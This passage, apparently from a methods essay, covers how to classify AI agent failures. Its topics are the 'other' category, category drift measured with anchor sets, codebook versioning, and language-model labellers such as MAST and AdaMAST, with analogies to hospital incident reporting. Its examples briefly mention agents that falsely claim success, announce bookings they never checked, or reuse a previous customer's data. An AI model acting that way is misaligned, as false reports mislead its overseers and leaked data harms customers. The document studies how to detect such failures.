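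Sometimes "other" is correct because the taxonomy has no category for the failure. PISA's developers built it from reports in primary and community care. When McFadzean and colleagues applied it to prisons, 47 of the 71 reports in the residual category concerned transport logistics. Anyone who regularly codes prison incidents would want a separate category for transport logistics.

Removing "other" from the form would not solve these problems. Gong warns that some incidents go unreported because staff can't find a suitable category, and the rest would receive whichever named label seemed closest. Mislabeled reports are harder to find than reports marked "other", because analysts have to reread the whole category instead of running a simple search.

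### How "other" inflates agreement

Two reviewers who both label a failure "other" count as agreeing, even if one means that a web page froze and the second means that the user changed their request. Suppose they sort 100 failures into three named categories and "other". Each reviewer uses every label 25 times, and they match on 20 failures for each label, including "other". Raw agreement is 80%, chance agreement is 25% and kappa is 0.73.

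The team then asks both reviewers what they meant by "other". On the 20 failures they both placed there, they describe the same problem in only eight. They therefore agree on 68 failures, not 80. If their descriptions fall into five kinds of problem, and each reviewer used each kind five times, the new figures are:

chance agreement = 3 × 0.25² + 5 × 0.05² = 0.20

kappa = (0.68 − 0.20) / (1 − 0.20) = 0.60

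Kappa corrects for reviewers who choose "other" at random, but not for those who choose it deliberately for different reasons. If the team has no descriptions to compare, it can report a range that contains the true raw agreement. The range runs from 60%, if all 20 shared uses of "other" count as disagreements, to 80%, if they all count as agreements.

Reviewers can also raise their agreement by labeling hard cases "other". The booking team's two reviewers disagreed on whether 16 episodes were "tool failure" or "repetition". If both had labeled those episodes "other", their raw agreement would have risen from 74% to 90%, but an engineer would have learned less about the failures from the labels.

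### Sorting 60 failures out of "other"

Suppose the booking team has labelled 300 failures and put 60 of them, or 20%, in "other". A reviewer rereads each of the 60 and first asks whether there is enough evidence to tell what happened. If there is, the reviewer asks whether more than one category fits and, if not, whether any does. The evidence question has to come first because a poorly recorded failure can seem to fit several categories or none.

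The reviewer finds that 25 lack evidence, 15 fit two categories and 20 fit none. Of those 20, 12 share a mechanism.

| What the reviewer finds | Failures | Example | Repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Too little evidence | 25 | The trace records that a call failed but not the error message | Log the full response from every tool |
| Two categories fit | 15 | The airline changed its date format without updating the documentation, so the agent's call failed | Write a boundary rule |
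| No category fits, shared mechanism | 12 | The agent booked a seat using details left in its memory from the previous customer | Add a category |
| No category fits, isolated cases | 8 | The user withdrew the request while the booking was going through | Keep in "other" with a one-sentence description |

A fix for one group would not help the others. If the team added categories in response to all 60 failures, reviewers would still have to guess about the 25 without an error message, and they would have more categories to confuse when coding the 15 that already fit two.

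For those 15, reviewers could compare the call with the documentation the agent received, and code it as a "tool failure" if it follows the documentation or a "wrong argument" if it doesn't. The example in the table would be a tool failure, because the agent followed the instructions it had.

Better logging can't restore error messages that nobody saved, so the 25 old traces should move to "insufficient evidence". If only five of the next 300 failures have too little evidence, compared with 25 before, the logging has probably fixed most of the problem.

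The 12 failures with a shared mechanism make up 4% of the 300 (95% confidence interval roughly 2% to 7%). That is common enough to justify a category, "wrong customer's data", particularly since the failure could expose private information. A severe failure can justify a category with far fewer cases. The true number may be higher than 12, because reviewers may have forced similar failures into "wrong argument" before the new category existed, so the team should search the other 240 for them. Bowditch and colleagues likewise went back and recoded all the relevant earlier items when they added a category for recommendations to share what an investigation had learned.

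After these changes, eight failures, or 2.7% of the 300, remain in "other". A second person should independently sort at least some of the original 60, because judgements about what fits a category can differ, as they did when Li and colleagues compared their failures with MAST.

The team can avoid much of this rereading by replacing the single "other" with three answers: "insufficient evidence", "fits more than one category" and "fits no category". Reviewers who choose the second should name the categories, and those who choose the third should describe the failure in a sentence. Dong and colleagues made a similar distinction between "other" and "ambiguous" in their audit of computer-use agents.

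van Moll, Egberts and colleagues (2023), in *The Nature, Causes, and Clinical Impact of Errors*, kept what they did know about incomplete cases. They classified 327 laboratory incidents by the step at which the error occurred, with separate labels for "unclassifiable" (5 incidents) and "other" (4). If they could tell only whether an error came before, during or after the analysis, they recorded that phase and marked the step "unknown", as they did for 28 incidents. A reviewer of agent traces could likewise record "tool failure, kind unknown", which still counts toward the total for tool failures.

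### Relabelling "other" centrally

Reporters at University Medical Center Utrecht, the hospital that van Moll and colleagues studied, only have to choose one of six named categories (medication, falls, behaviour, information technology, medical devices and the online patient portal) or "other". A central registry then gives each "other" incident a more specific label based on its description.

The registry has a "diagnostics" label that isn't on the reporter's list. In 2017 and 2018, it covered 949 of the hospital's 11,827 incidents, or 8%. The staff who reported these incidents weren't wrong to choose "other", because the form gave them no better option and someone would read their descriptions. This arrangement spares hurried staff a long menu and leaves the finer distinctions to people who see many incidents and can learn the categories.

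The registry relabels only incidents filed under "other", so a laboratory error that a nurse files under "medication" may stay there. To catch such cases, van Moll and colleagues also searched the remaining categories for incidents located in a laboratory. The approach makes practical sense, but they don't report how consistently the registry assigns its labels.

Central relabelling also has to happen soon after the incident. Half of the reports in AHRQ's database arrived more than 1.6 years after somebody first filed them, partly because organisations submitted old records in bulk. By then, few reporters could supply a missing detail. An agent team may have only weeks before it deletes its logs or changes the tool involved.

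The booking team could adapt the Utrecht practice by letting customer-service staff choose from five or six plain categories and "other". A trained reviewer would relabel every "other" within a few days and keep the original label. The reviewer should also relabel a random sample from the named categories, because checking only "other" would miss failures filed under the wrong name.

Software can reduce the amount of reading needed. One team trained a model to reclassify "miscellaneous" reports and built it into a dashboard for patient-safety analysts. The analysts found it helpful, but what they required of the model before accepting its label varied with their role and experience. Chen trained a classifier on the seven most common event types in the maternity reports, and it classified 95 of 126 test reports correctly (75%). The proposed interface would show staff the two most likely types,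 with an explanation, and let them choose.

Such a classifier can help with a report that belongs in an existing category, but it will also put a new kind of failure into one of those categories. Chen's can assign only seven types, although 27% of the original reports belonged to the other 18. Grouping reports by the similarity of their text, without fixed categories, is better suited to finding new kinds of failure. Mathematica's *Using machine learning to explore patient safety event trends and characteristics* describes using this method to find topics that the form's fields don't capture. AHRQ has also commissioned or carried out a machine analysis of the text in 57,234 randomly chosen "Other" reports from July 2024 to June 2025. AHRQ's *NPSD Data Spotlights* presents it as a search for the reports' most common themes. For the booking team, grouping might bring together the 12 failures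 involving the previous customer's details, but neither grouping nor a classifier could recover the 25 missing error messages.

A team should be careful about setting a target for "other", because reviewers can meet it by choosing a broad category instead. In De Feijter and colleagues' study, every incident fitted one of the ICPS's 13 types, which they took as a sign that the classification was suitable. But one of those types, "clinical process/procedure", covers everything from missed diagnoses to postponed operations, and it accounted for 51% of the Australian investigations. A category that broad can hide as much detail as "other" does. The Australian researchers could still tell the incidents apart because they had also coded them one level down, where the largest group, problems with diagnosis or assessment, made up 18%.

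## Category drift and how to detect it

Suppose "repetition" made up 20% of the booking team's failures in spring and 32% in autumn. The agent may now be retrying hopeless calls more often, but three other changes could produce the same increase.

| What changed | Example | How to check |
|---|---|---|
| The agent's failures | A new model retries more | Reviewers still give old traces the same labels, and the rise appears within each type of task |
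| Reviewers' reading of the category | Reviewers start counting reworded calls as identical | Relabel old traces under the same codebook |
| The codebook | The team lowers the minimum from three identical calls to two | Label one set of traces under both versions |
| The mix of tasks or reporters | The agent handles more bookings and fewer refunds | Compare each type of task separately |

Category drift is a change in how reviewers interpret the failure categories. It leaves no record, so it is harder to notice than codebook edits, which a team can look up, or changes in its tasks, which it can find by counting them.

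A category's overall share can rise entirely because the mix of failed tasks has changed. If repetition occurs in 40% of booking failures and 10% of refund failures, its overall share rises from 20% to 32% when bookings go from a third of all failures to 73%, even though the agent has become no worse at either task.

### England's change of reporting system

England's hospital data show how hard it is to separate these changes when several happen at once. Staff reported incidents to the National Reporting and Learning System (NRLS) from 2003. Its replacement, Learn from Patient Safety Events (LFPSE), opened in July 2021, and the old system closed in June 2024. NHS England's *NRLS to LFPSE Transition Report (January 2021 to December 2024)* compares the average number of reports per month when each system was dominant.

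| Physical harm | NRLS, January 2021 to September 2023 | LFPSE, July to December 2024 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 144,163 | 149,026 | +3.4% |
| Low | 52,780 | 68,544 | +29.9% |
| Moderate | 6,160 | 11,660 | +89.3% |
| Severe | 642 | 1,199 | +86.9% |
| Fatal | 558 | 1,273 | +128.0% |

Reports of fatal incidents more than doubled, while the total in the table rose by 13%. NHS England thinks a real increase in harm is unlikely. Its possible explanations include staff who don't know the new system, less attention to minor incidents, a different set of reporting organisations, and the loss of a step that checked harm levels before hospitals uploaded their data.

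The lost check is a plausible explanation. Reports typically reached the old system 18 to 32 days after the incident, but they reach the new one the same day, when staff know less about the outcome. But staff can correct a report later, and NHS England extracted the data in January 2026, more than a year after the period ended, so the explanation holds only if many early labels were still uncorrected by then.

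The wording of the harm levels may matter more. The old "death" level, renamed "fatal" in the new system, required that the incident had caused the death. According to NHS England's *Learn from patient safety events service data principles* (2021), staff using the new form should choose "fatal" if there is "at least a slight possibility" that the incident contributed. A doctor who thinks a late antibiotic probably made no difference, but can't rule it out, would choose "fatal" only on the new form. This difference could explain much of the rise in fatal incidents. The transition report describes the levels as the same in both systems, with clearer definitions, and doesn't test the effect by labelling the same incidents under both definitions.

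The new form also affects the count of harmless incidents. The old system counted a prevented incident as "no harm". In the new system, about 18,400 reports a month have no harm level, probably because no patient was involved, and the table omits them. Adding them to "no harm" would increase that category's rise from 3.4% to about 16%.

The mix of reporters changed too. Over the four years, pharmacies sent 92,865 reports to the old system and 15,739 to the new one, while family doctors' practices sent 1,029 to the old system and 4,999 to the new one. Primary care supplied only about 1% of reports to either system, so this change explains little of the overall rise. Reorganisation can have a larger effect on the counts for smaller groups. NHS England's *NRLS organisation patient safety incident reports* (2021) found that reports from specialist acute hospital trusts fell by 21.5% in a year.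 Hospitals had postponed much planned care, but part of the fall may also be because a specialist trust had merged into a non-specialist one.

Timing also complicates the comparison, because reports to the old system peaked every May and November, when hospitals submitted large batches before publication deadlines. NHS England's *NRLS national patient safety incident reports* (2022) therefore recommends comparing a quarter or half-year only with the same period a year earlier. The transition report instead compares a 33-month period with a six-month one, but seasonal variation is unlikely to double the number of fatal incidents.

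Most organisations kept sending reports to the old system after joining the new one. NHS England doesn't know how many incidents they reported twice, so adding the two systems' counts could inflate the total. The datasets have no shared identifier for each incident, so analysts can't compare an incident's two labels to measure the effect of the new form directly. The data principles warn against treating the two systems' figures as one continuous series. An agent team that changes its labelling form should label the same traces with both forms for a while and keep the trace numbers so it can compare the labels.

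### New circumstances without new definitions

Reminding people of an unchanged definition can also change counts. In October 2020 and March 2021, NHS England reminded hospitals which COVID-19 infections counted as caught in hospital and that these infections were patient-safety incidents. NHS England's *NRLS national patient safety incident reports* (2021) says the reminders contributed to a "sharp rise" in infection-control reports, in a year when total reports fell by 6.1%.

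The pandemic also increased infections, and the commentary doesn't separate the two effects or give a count for the category. Asking staff to label the same written cases before and after the reminder would have helped separate them. A codebook's version number wouldn't reveal this kind of change, so a team should also log the dates of training sessions and reminders to reviewers about a rule.

New circumstances don't always require new categories. *Analysis of applying a patient safety taxonomy* (Purchase, Cooper and colleagues, 2023) examined whether the PISA classification needed new codes for the pandemic. The researchers coded reports from patients in the UK and family doctors in France during the first wave, and listed possible additions such as "patient fearful of attending healthcare service". Six experts discussed the results and concluded that PISA needed no new or amended codes.

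In one report, a patient died of a haemorrhage after a relative, afraid of COVID-19, did not take them to hospital. The existing code for patient or family behaviour covered the relative's decision, and the date of the report supplied the context. The pandemic's effects were also visible in the existing categories. Of the 148 incidents that patients reported, 26% were environmental hazards, such as being unable to keep a distance from others, and another 26% were difficulties getting care. The experts noted that earlier studies had used these codes less often.

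Two of the six experts had helped develop PISA, so this wasn't an independent test, but the reasoning is sound. The World Health Organization added emergency COVID-19 codes to its classification of diseases because that classification records diagnoses. PISA records how care went wrong, and a new disease can make care go wrong in familiar ways. Similarly, a team that replaces its agent's model should record the model's name in a separate field and keep "repetition" unchanged, unless the new model fails in ways that the codebook doesn't cover.

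### Criteria drift

Reviewers can change their standards within one afternoon. Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues (2024), in *Who Validates the Validators?*, watched nine practitioners grade a language model's outputs while building automatic checks for them. The model's default task was to extract named entities, such as people and companies, from 100 tweets. Participants needed criteria to grade the outputs, but grading led them to change those criteria, which the researchers call criteria drift.

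Some participants added criteria when they saw new kinds of bad output, and others reinterpreted the criteria they already had. Two began by rejecting any output containing an entity that wasn't a proper noun, then decided to accept outputs in which most entities were proper nouns. One of these two sometimes gave a bad grade to an output they thought was acceptable, to be consistent with their earlier grades, so their labels would have looked stable even though their judgement had changed.

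Criteria drift is useful while a team is writing the codebook for a failure taxonomy because it exposes missing rules, as long as the team later redoes its early labels. One participant suggested requiring people to look at 20 or more examples before choosing criteria.

*Designing Staged Evaluation Workflows for LLMs* (2024) raises the question of how much apparent category drift is genuine and how much is a reaction to the particular outputs reviewers saw. A reviewer who has just read ten traces with reworded searches may broaden "repetition" to include them, even if such searches are rare elsewhere. The team can test the revised rule on a fresh random batch. If reviewers immediately want to change it again, they probably fitted it too closely to the first batch.

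### Three versions of MAST

MAST is an example of how hard it is to compare figures between versions of a taxonomy. Cemri and colleagues have published three versions of it, each with 14 categories in three groups.

| | First version | Second version | Third version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traces | More than 150 | More than 200 | 1,642 |
| Name of first group | Specification and system design failures | Specification issues | System design issues |
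| Its share of labels | 37.2% | 41.8% | 44.2% |
| Misalignment between agents | 31.4% | 36.9% | 32.4% |
| Verification | 31.4% | 21.3% | 23.5% |

The first group's name changed, but the second and third versions define it in the same words, as failures that come from system design decisions and poor or ambiguous prompts. The verification group, which the first version called "task verification and termination", still includes stopping too early.

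Verification's share fell by ten points between the first two versions. The second version added traces from two more systems, and some of the older labels seem to have changed too, so the drop doesn't show that agents got better at checking their work. The share for ignoring another agent's input fell from 4.71% to 0.17%, which implies a drop from 18 labels to one. If the second collection includes the traces from the first, new traces can't explain that drop, so someone must have relabelled old ones, either because the definition had changed or because they read it differently.

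The most visible change between the second and third versions is the mix of systems. The third version has 30 traces from each of seven systems, plus 1,432 more from only four of them. Repeated steps fell from 17.1% to 15.7% of labels, but the change in mix could explain the entire fall. This failure was especially common in OpenManus and HyperAgent in the second version, and those two systems supply only 60 of the third version's 1,642 traces. The figures may also have been affected by a change of reviewer, since people labelled some of the traces in the second version and a language model labelled all of those in the third.

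### Using an anchor set

A team can measure category drift by having reviewers periodically relabel the same traces. Because the traces stay fixed, any change in their labels must come from the labelling, not from a change in the agent.

1. Draw an anchor set at random from the failures in the first period, for example 200 traces. Leave out any trace that appears in the codebook or in training.
2. Record the labels that reviewers gave these traces in the ordinary way, along with the codebook version.
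3. Every three months, mix the anchor traces into the normal workload. Hide their dates, model names and earlier labels, so that reviewers don't know which traces are anchors.
4. For each category, count how many anchor traces entered it and how many left it.
5. Compare the change in the anchor set with the change in new failures.

In the booking team's case, "repetition" rose from 20% to 32% of new failures. Over the same period, the share of the 200 anchor traces with that label rose from 20% to 28%. If the drift affects both sets alike, about 8 of the 12 percentage points come from changes in labelling and the other 4 from changes in the agent.

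These estimates are uncertain. If reviewers moved 20 anchor traces into the category and 4 out of it, the 95% interval for the drift is roughly 3 to 13 points. If the team also labelled 300 new failures in each period, the interval for the remaining change is about −4 to 12 points. The team can be fairly confident that its reviewers have drifted, but it can't tell whether the agent repeats itself more than before.

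The numbers of traces entering and leaving the category matter as well as the total. Here 20 entered and 4 left, so reviewers are mostly reading the category more broadly. If 40 had entered and 24 had left, the total would still have risen by 16, but the main problem would be inconsistency.

Subtracting one change from the other works only if the category is about as common in the anchor set as in the new failures. Here, reviewers kept the label on 90% of the traces that had it and added it to 12.5% of those that didn't. If the team had deliberately filled half the anchor set with repetition, the same behaviour would have raised its share only from 50% to about 51%, hiding nearly all the drift. Applying the two rates to the new failures avoids this problem. If x is the share that reviewers would have called repetition in spring, then

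0.90x + 0.125(1 − x) = 0.32

which gives x = 0.25. By this calculation, about 5 of the 12 points come from the agent and 7 from labelling.

The team may also want to correct for each reviewer separately, since one person may have drifted while the others haven't. *Scientific judgment drifts over time in AI ideation* (2025) did this with people who rated research ideas in two waves. They rated a set of control ideas both times, and the study subtracted each person's change on the control ideas from their second-wave ratings of new ideas.

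Frequent checks produce false alarms. A team that tests for drift every month at the usual 5% level has a 46% chance of at least one false alarm in a year, if the tests are independent. *Who Drifted* (Li, 2026) reports that when a language model scored a product continuously, a standard test repeated after every new observation raised a false alarm in 75% of streams in which nothing had changed. An alternative designed for continuous checking compared the scoring model's current scores on an anchor set with fixed human labels. It detected a switch to a different version of the scoring model in all 60 runs and never attributed the change to the product. The experiments used quality scores, but the same reasoning applies to failure categories. A team that checks only monthly can use a stricter threshold, such as 0.4% for each of 12 checks.

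Anchor sets also have limits. Reviewers may remember memorable traces, so the team should keep some anchors in reserve. If the reviewers change, the anchor set measures the combined effect of drift and turnover unless the team analyses those who remain separately. Movement away from the original labels may be an improvement, because those labels could have been wrong. Old traces also can't show how reviewers handle a kind of failure that didn't exist when the team drew the set, so the team should add a new batch of anchors once or twice a year and keep relabelling the old ones.

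### Numbering and changing the codebook

Every codebook should have a version number, and every label should carry that number, the date and the reviewer's name or model version. Published counts should also include the date the team extracted them. NHS England asks for this in its LFPSE tables, because staff can revise a report as an investigation progresses.

What the team must do with its old labels depends on the edit:

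| Edit | Old labels | Trend line |
|---|---|---|
| Rename a category | Change the name | Continue |
| Clarify an entry without meaning to move any cases | Check the anchor set | Continue if the labels hold |
| Merge two categories | Combine them, counting an episode once if it had both labels | Recalculate from the start |
| Split a category | Reread its episodes | Recalculate if the traces still exist |
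| Move a boundary | Relabel a sample from both sides | Adjust, or start a new series |
| Add a category | Search "other" and the nearest categories | Start where the search began |

Reviewers may fail to follow an edit to the codebook. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) tested a language model that judged answers to health questions. Reversing the meaning of a criterion should have reversed the model's verdict, but it did so for only 16.8% of answers from one model and 32.2% from another. Another language model wrote the reversed criteria, and some may have been imperfect even though the researchers checked them by hand. A team should still test any edit on traces whose labels ought to change and on traces whose labels ought to stay the same.

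If rereading every old trace would take too long, a mapping table can estimate how the old totals would look under the new codebook. Suppose the booking team splits "tool failure" into "service unavailable" and "malformed response". It relabels a random 50 of its 300 old tool failures:

| New label | Sample of 50 | Estimate for all 300 |
|---|---|---|
| Service unavailable | 30 | 180 |
| Malformed response | 15 | 90 |
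| Wrong argument | 5 | 30 |

The last row shows that the split also corrected some old mistakes. The table doesn't identify which 180 failures were outages, so an engineer who wants to examine them still has to reread the traces. It also leaves out any outages that reviewers had filed under another category. The proportions may be wrong for individual months, since a month with a long outage would have had far more than 60% in the first row.

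The team should start a new series if it can't label the same traces under both versions of the taxonomy, or if the correction would be larger than the changes it wants to detect. The chart should show a break at the date the new series starts. The UK's Department of Health and Social Care follows similar rules when it revises its statistics. It explains the reason for the change, publishes a direct comparison of the original and revised figures, and explores ways to keep the series consistent.

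### How often to change the categories

Categories can drift even when the codebook never changes. When a new kind of failure appears, reviewers have to put it in "other" or stretch an existing category to fit, which changes what that category covers. Frequent revision avoids this but splits the counts into short series that can't be compared directly. AdaMAST, for example, revises its categories while they are in use, so anyone plotting its counts over time would need to relabel older traces or allow for each revision.

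PISA, which its developers refined over nine years, suggests a workable compromise. When coders find something important that no code describes, they write a note, and the group decides whether to add a code or broaden an existing definition. An agent team could collect such notes for three months, then make all its changes at once and relabel the anchor set under both versions. If a severe new failure appears, the team should revise the taxonomy before the next scheduled revision.

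The right balance also depends on what the team is about to decide. A team that has just introduced a retry limit should leave the definition of "repetition" alone until it has measured the effect. A team that has just replaced its booking agent with one that works through a web browser benefits less from keeping its categories stable, because many of them describe calls that the new agent never makes.

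## Language models as reviewers and taxonomy builders

The experts who labelled Who&When spent nearly half an hour on each trace. At that pace, labelling the roughly 6,000 failed runs that Shi and colleagues analysed for Harbor-Index would have taken about 2,700 hours, so they had a language model do most of it. A team that does this needs to know how often the model's labels match those of careful human reviewers.

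### Setting up a model to label traces

A model needs at least the evidence a human reviewer gets. Shi and colleagues gave Gemini 3.1 Pro the task's instructions, a working solution, the checker's code and output, and the full trace. The prompt defined 12 categories, and the model could choose up to three, citing evidence for each. *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch* used an agent to review its 800 traces so that the reviewer could also consider the files each run produced.

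For the booking agent, a good answer would give the category "repetition", the range "steps 3 to 7" and the repeated call copied word for word. A short program can then reject any answer whose quotation doesn't appear in the trace. This check catches invented quotations, but not real ones that don't support the label.

A model should decide whether a run succeeded before it assigns failure categories, as human reviewers do. *Fantastic Adaptive Taxonomies and How to Use Them* describes an experiment in which two models predicted whether an agent had solved a mathematics problem. When the researchers made the models check the run against every failure category first, balanced accuracy (the average of accuracy on successes and on failures) fell by 0.13 to 0.24. The models found real mistakes in the run and concluded that it had failed, even when the agent had recovered from them.

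Shi and colleagues got better results from one prompt containing all 12 category definitions than from asking a separate yes-or-no question about each category, which also took 12 times as many calls. They think that having to pick from a list made the model choose a category, whereas it tended to answer "no" to each separate question. The comparison covered one model and one taxonomy, so a team should try both arrangements on its own traces.

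Changes in wording can have large effects. For the category "agent timeout", the original short definition gave a kappa of 0.48 against human labels. With a long instruction to rank timeouts above categories about the content of the work, the model never chose the category, and kappa was 0. A program could find most timeouts without a language model, because they normally leave an error message or a run time close to the limit. It could also find most identical repeated calls.

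### How examples improved MAST's annotator

Cemri and colleagues used OpenAI's o1 model to label the 1,642 traces in the latest MAST collection. The prompt contained the trace, the definitions of the 14 categories and some human-labelled examples. They tested the model on other traces from their human agreement studies, with and without the examples.

| | Without examples | With examples |
|---|---|---|
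| Accuracy | 89% | 94% |
| Recall: share of the human labels that o1 also gave | 62% | 77% |
| Precision: share of o1's labels that people had also given | 68% | 83% |
| Kappa | 0.58 | 0.77 |

Accuracy makes both versions look better than they are. Judging from the other figures, a category applied in about 16% of cases, so a model that always answered "no" would have been about 84% accurate. Without examples, o1 was only five points more accurate.

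For every 100 failures that people had labelled, o1 with examples found 77 and added about 15 that people hadn't labelled, for a total of 92. Without examples, it found 62 and added about 29, for a total of 91. The totals are almost the same, although o1 missed 38 of the labelled failures without examples and only 23 with them. A total close to the human count is therefore poor evidence that an engineer can trust the label on a particular trace.

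The test was also small, covering at most the 21 traces that people labelled in the agreement studies. Those traces had perhaps 46 human labels spread over 14 categories, too few to test the rare categories. The later check on two unfamiliar systems compared human labels with each other, so it doesn't show how well o1 did there. Another 400 of the 1,642 traces came from agents running on Qwen and CodeLlama models, and people had labelled no traces from either.

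### What a score against people depends on

Shi and colleagues measured their model against the two human panels that had labelled 182 traces. Its pooled kappa was 0.51, compared with 0.66 between the panels. The real gap is probably wider, because the researchers reworded the definitions over 14 rounds using the same 182 traces, and the final wording may suit those traces better than new ones. Another reason is that the model's score covers only the 12 categories on which people agreed reasonably well, while the human score also includes six harder ones.

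The two scores also use different standards, because the researchers compared the panels with each other but compared the model with the union of both panels' labels. Even a third human panel would probably miss some of those labels.

The model scored below 0.5 on "false success claim" and "unverified claim", although the human panels had agreed well on both. For "unverified claim", it flagged roughly a tenth as many traces as people did. The booking agent's announcement of a reservation it never looked up would belong in that category, so this model would probably miss many failures like it. Shi and colleagues sensibly report separate results only for the six categories on which the model reached 0.5. On those six, the model averaged 0.61, compared with 0.71 for the panels.

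A model's measured agreement with human reviewers can also be too high if the reviewers saw a model's suggestions before choosing their labels. Li and colleagues had DeepSeek-V3.1 label all their failure episodes three times, took the majority answer, and compared it with the main human reviewer's label. But they also used language models to suggest candidate labels, and if the main reviewer saw these suggestions, the human labels were not fully independent of the model. Li and colleagues rightly treat this comparison only as supporting evidence and report agreement between two people separately.

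A model's average agreement with human reviewers can hide errors concentrated in one of the agent setups a team wants to compare, and those errors could create or hide a difference between the setups. For *Ask Your Advisor*, Gemini 3.1 Pro applied MAST's categories to more than 1,600 failed traces. Because the same model was also the agents' advisor, the researchers had people check 40 traces, ten from each of four setups. People chose the same primary category as the model in 35. They agreed with it on all ten traces from agents working without an advisor, but on only seven of ten from agents using the paper's own method for deciding when to ask for advice. With so few traces, the true agreement rate for that method could be anywhere from about 40% to 89%.

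In a fairer test, at least two people and the model label the same fresh traces without seeing each other's labels. The team then compares human–human agreement with human–model agreement for each category. Dong and colleagues' audit of computer-use agents made this comparison for verdicts and found that the model agreed with people much less than people agreed with each other. The team should write the prompt without using the test traces, and the human reviewers should include some who didn't write the codebook.

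### Why agreement between models is weak evidence

Comparing two models with each other is cheaper than collecting human labels, but models that agree more often can be less reliable when they agree, because they may be making the same mistakes. Suppose each of two models answers a yes-or-no question wrongly on 20% of traces. If their mistakes are unrelated, they agree on 68% of traces, and about 6% of their shared answers are wrong. If they make exactly the same mistakes, they agree on every trace, and 20% of their shared answers are wrong.

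Different models can easily make the same mistakes because they learn from overlapping text and a team usually gives them the same prompt, with the same ambiguities and missing evidence. Running one model several times is an even weaker check, because it mostly shows random variation in that model's answers.

To select tasks for Harbor-Index, for example, Shi and colleagues asked Gemini 3 Flash to judge whether each difficult task was well specified and hard for legitimate reasons. On 74 tasks, Claude Opus 4.7 gave the same verdict 89% of the time, for a kappa of 0.75. Fourteen people then applied the same criteria to the 307 tasks that Gemini 3 Flash had passed and kept just over 110. Some of the rejections may reflect reasonable differences of opinion, but a kappa of 0.75 between the models would not have led one to expect that people would reject nearly two-thirds of those tasks.

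Low agreement is more informative than high agreement, because when two models give different labels that are mutually exclusive, at least one must be wrong. For BenchTrace, Huang and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Flash label failures in 1,821 runs across six sets of tasks. Kappa for failure type ranged from 0.23 to 0.64.

| Tasks | Categories | Average steps per run | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
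| BabyAI (navigating a grid) | 9 | 107 | 0.23 |
| Jericho (text adventures) | 6 | 96 | 0.30 |
| AlfWorld (household chores) | 9 | 44 | 0.40 |
| Group travel planning | 4 | 7 | 0.43 |
| ScienceWorld (science experiments) | 15 | 83 | 0.53 |
| Bundled web shopping | 7 | 6 | 0.64 |

Even these figures overstate the models' agreement, because they cover only failures that both models considered central to the outcome and placed in largely the same steps. Both models also started from the same rule-generated draft annotation. Huang and colleagues attribute the low scores on Jericho and BabyAI to more complex taxonomies. The number of categories can't be the reason, since ScienceWorld has the most categories and the second-highest kappa. Jericho and BabyAI have the longest runs, which may be part of the reason.

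A human expert settled the two models' conflicts over central failures. This is a good use of an expert's time, but it doesn't correct mistakes that both models made. Minor failures kept the models' labels, which Huang and colleagues warn are more likely to be wrong.

### How AdaMAST builds a taxonomy

Models can also propose the categories. For Harbor-Index, Shi and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.7 read a sample of failed traces and write one sentence on the cause of each failure. They grouped the sentences into candidate categories, which the researchers then reviewed and merged. AdaMAST goes further and has models do all of this work. Several of MAST's developers built it, mainly to give agents feedback on their own failures, and *Fantastic Adaptive Taxonomies and How to Use Them* sets out the method in four phases:

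1. **Analysis.** A model reads a sample of traces and describes the tasks, the agents' roles and how the agents are connected. A program without a language model also looks for signs of trouble such as loops, refusals, tool errors and answers that break off.
2. **Curation.** The model proposes categories on three fixed axes. System-level failures call for a repair to the harness, role-specific failures call for a change to one agent's role, and domain-specific failures call for more knowledge of the task. The model makes two passes over each axis and merges the results.
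3. **Consolidation.** The model removes duplicates across the axes, checks that each category is on the right one, and looks for overlaps and gaps.
4. **Agreement gate.** Four model reviewers apply the draft to traces that played no part in writing it.

For the booking agent, "retries an unchanged call" might become a system-level category, and "misreads the airline's date format" might become a domain-specific one. When an agent works alone, the role axis may stay empty or contain phases of the work, such as planning and checking.

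For the system-level and domain-specific axes, the model first suggests categories for what commonly goes wrong in such systems, then keeps only those that the traces support. This could create the same blind spots as starting from a theory, although the model can add categories as it reads the traces. Across 203 taxonomies, the median draft began with 24 categories and ended with 20.

To test the draft taxonomy, the four models first list the errors in each trace independently and keep those that at least two of them found. They then assign each error to an axis and a category, and discuss their choices for up to two rounds. The draft passes if the average kappa between pairs of models reaches 0.75 and coverage, which measures how much of the observed failure the categories account for, reaches 0.70. If it doesn't pass, the models merge, add or redefine categories and try again on five new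 traces, for up to five rounds.

Passing this gate is easier than a kappa of 0.75 suggests. The score measures agreement on the broad area of failure, not on the specific categories an engineer would use. The models have also already agreed on which errors exist, and they carry decision rules and examples from one round to the next. With only five traces per round, a draft can also pass by luck. If the chance of that is one in five in each round, the chance of passing at least once in five rounds is 67%. The most important limit, which the AdaMAST paper acknowledges, is that the gate shows that models can apply the categories consistently, not that the categories are correct.

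The same editing process continues after the taxonomy is in use. When the agent changes, the models apply the current categories to recent traces and propose further edits. In one long experiment on olympiad problems, three revisions reduced the taxonomy from 36 categories to 16.

AdaMAST produces very different lists for different kinds of work. Across six domains, two lists shared an average of 14% of their combined categories. When its developers reduced the lists to broad failures such as looping, the overlap rose to 50%. They take the low overlap between the full lists as evidence that a fixed list would miss a great deal. Some of the difference may instead come from the model dividing up similar failures in different ways. Running the method twice on the same traces would show how much.

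### Testing AdaMAST on TRAIL

To test whether people would recognise AdaMAST's categories, its developers used TRAIL, a dataset that Deshpande and colleagues published in 2025. It contains 117 traces of agents answering questions from GAIA, a benchmark for general-purpose assistants. Four software-engineering experts labelled the errors using a hand-written list of 20 categories.

AdaMAST produced 29 categories without using the experts' labels. Four models (Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.4, GPT-5.4-mini and Gemini 2.5 Pro) then labelled the traces, once with the hand-written list and once with AdaMAST's. Their kappa with the experts was 0.516 using the hand-written list and 0.682 using AdaMAST's, even though the experts had used the hand-written list. The full procedure, in which the models also quoted evidence and discussed their answers, reached 0.725.

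These scores cover only three broad areas: reasoning, planning and system errors. If the experts said an agent had misread a tool's output and the models said it had misunderstood the question, the two answers would count as agreement because both are reasoning errors.

The 0.682 and 0.725 also use different rules for when an area counts. The rule for 0.682 required only one of the four models to flag the area, and the rule for 0.725 required at least two. The table compares the procedures under the same rule.

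| Procedure with AdaMAST's categories | At least 1 model | At least 2 models | At least 3 models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic prompt | 0.682 | 0.500 | 0.307 |
| With discussion | 0.692 | 0.590 | 0.439 |
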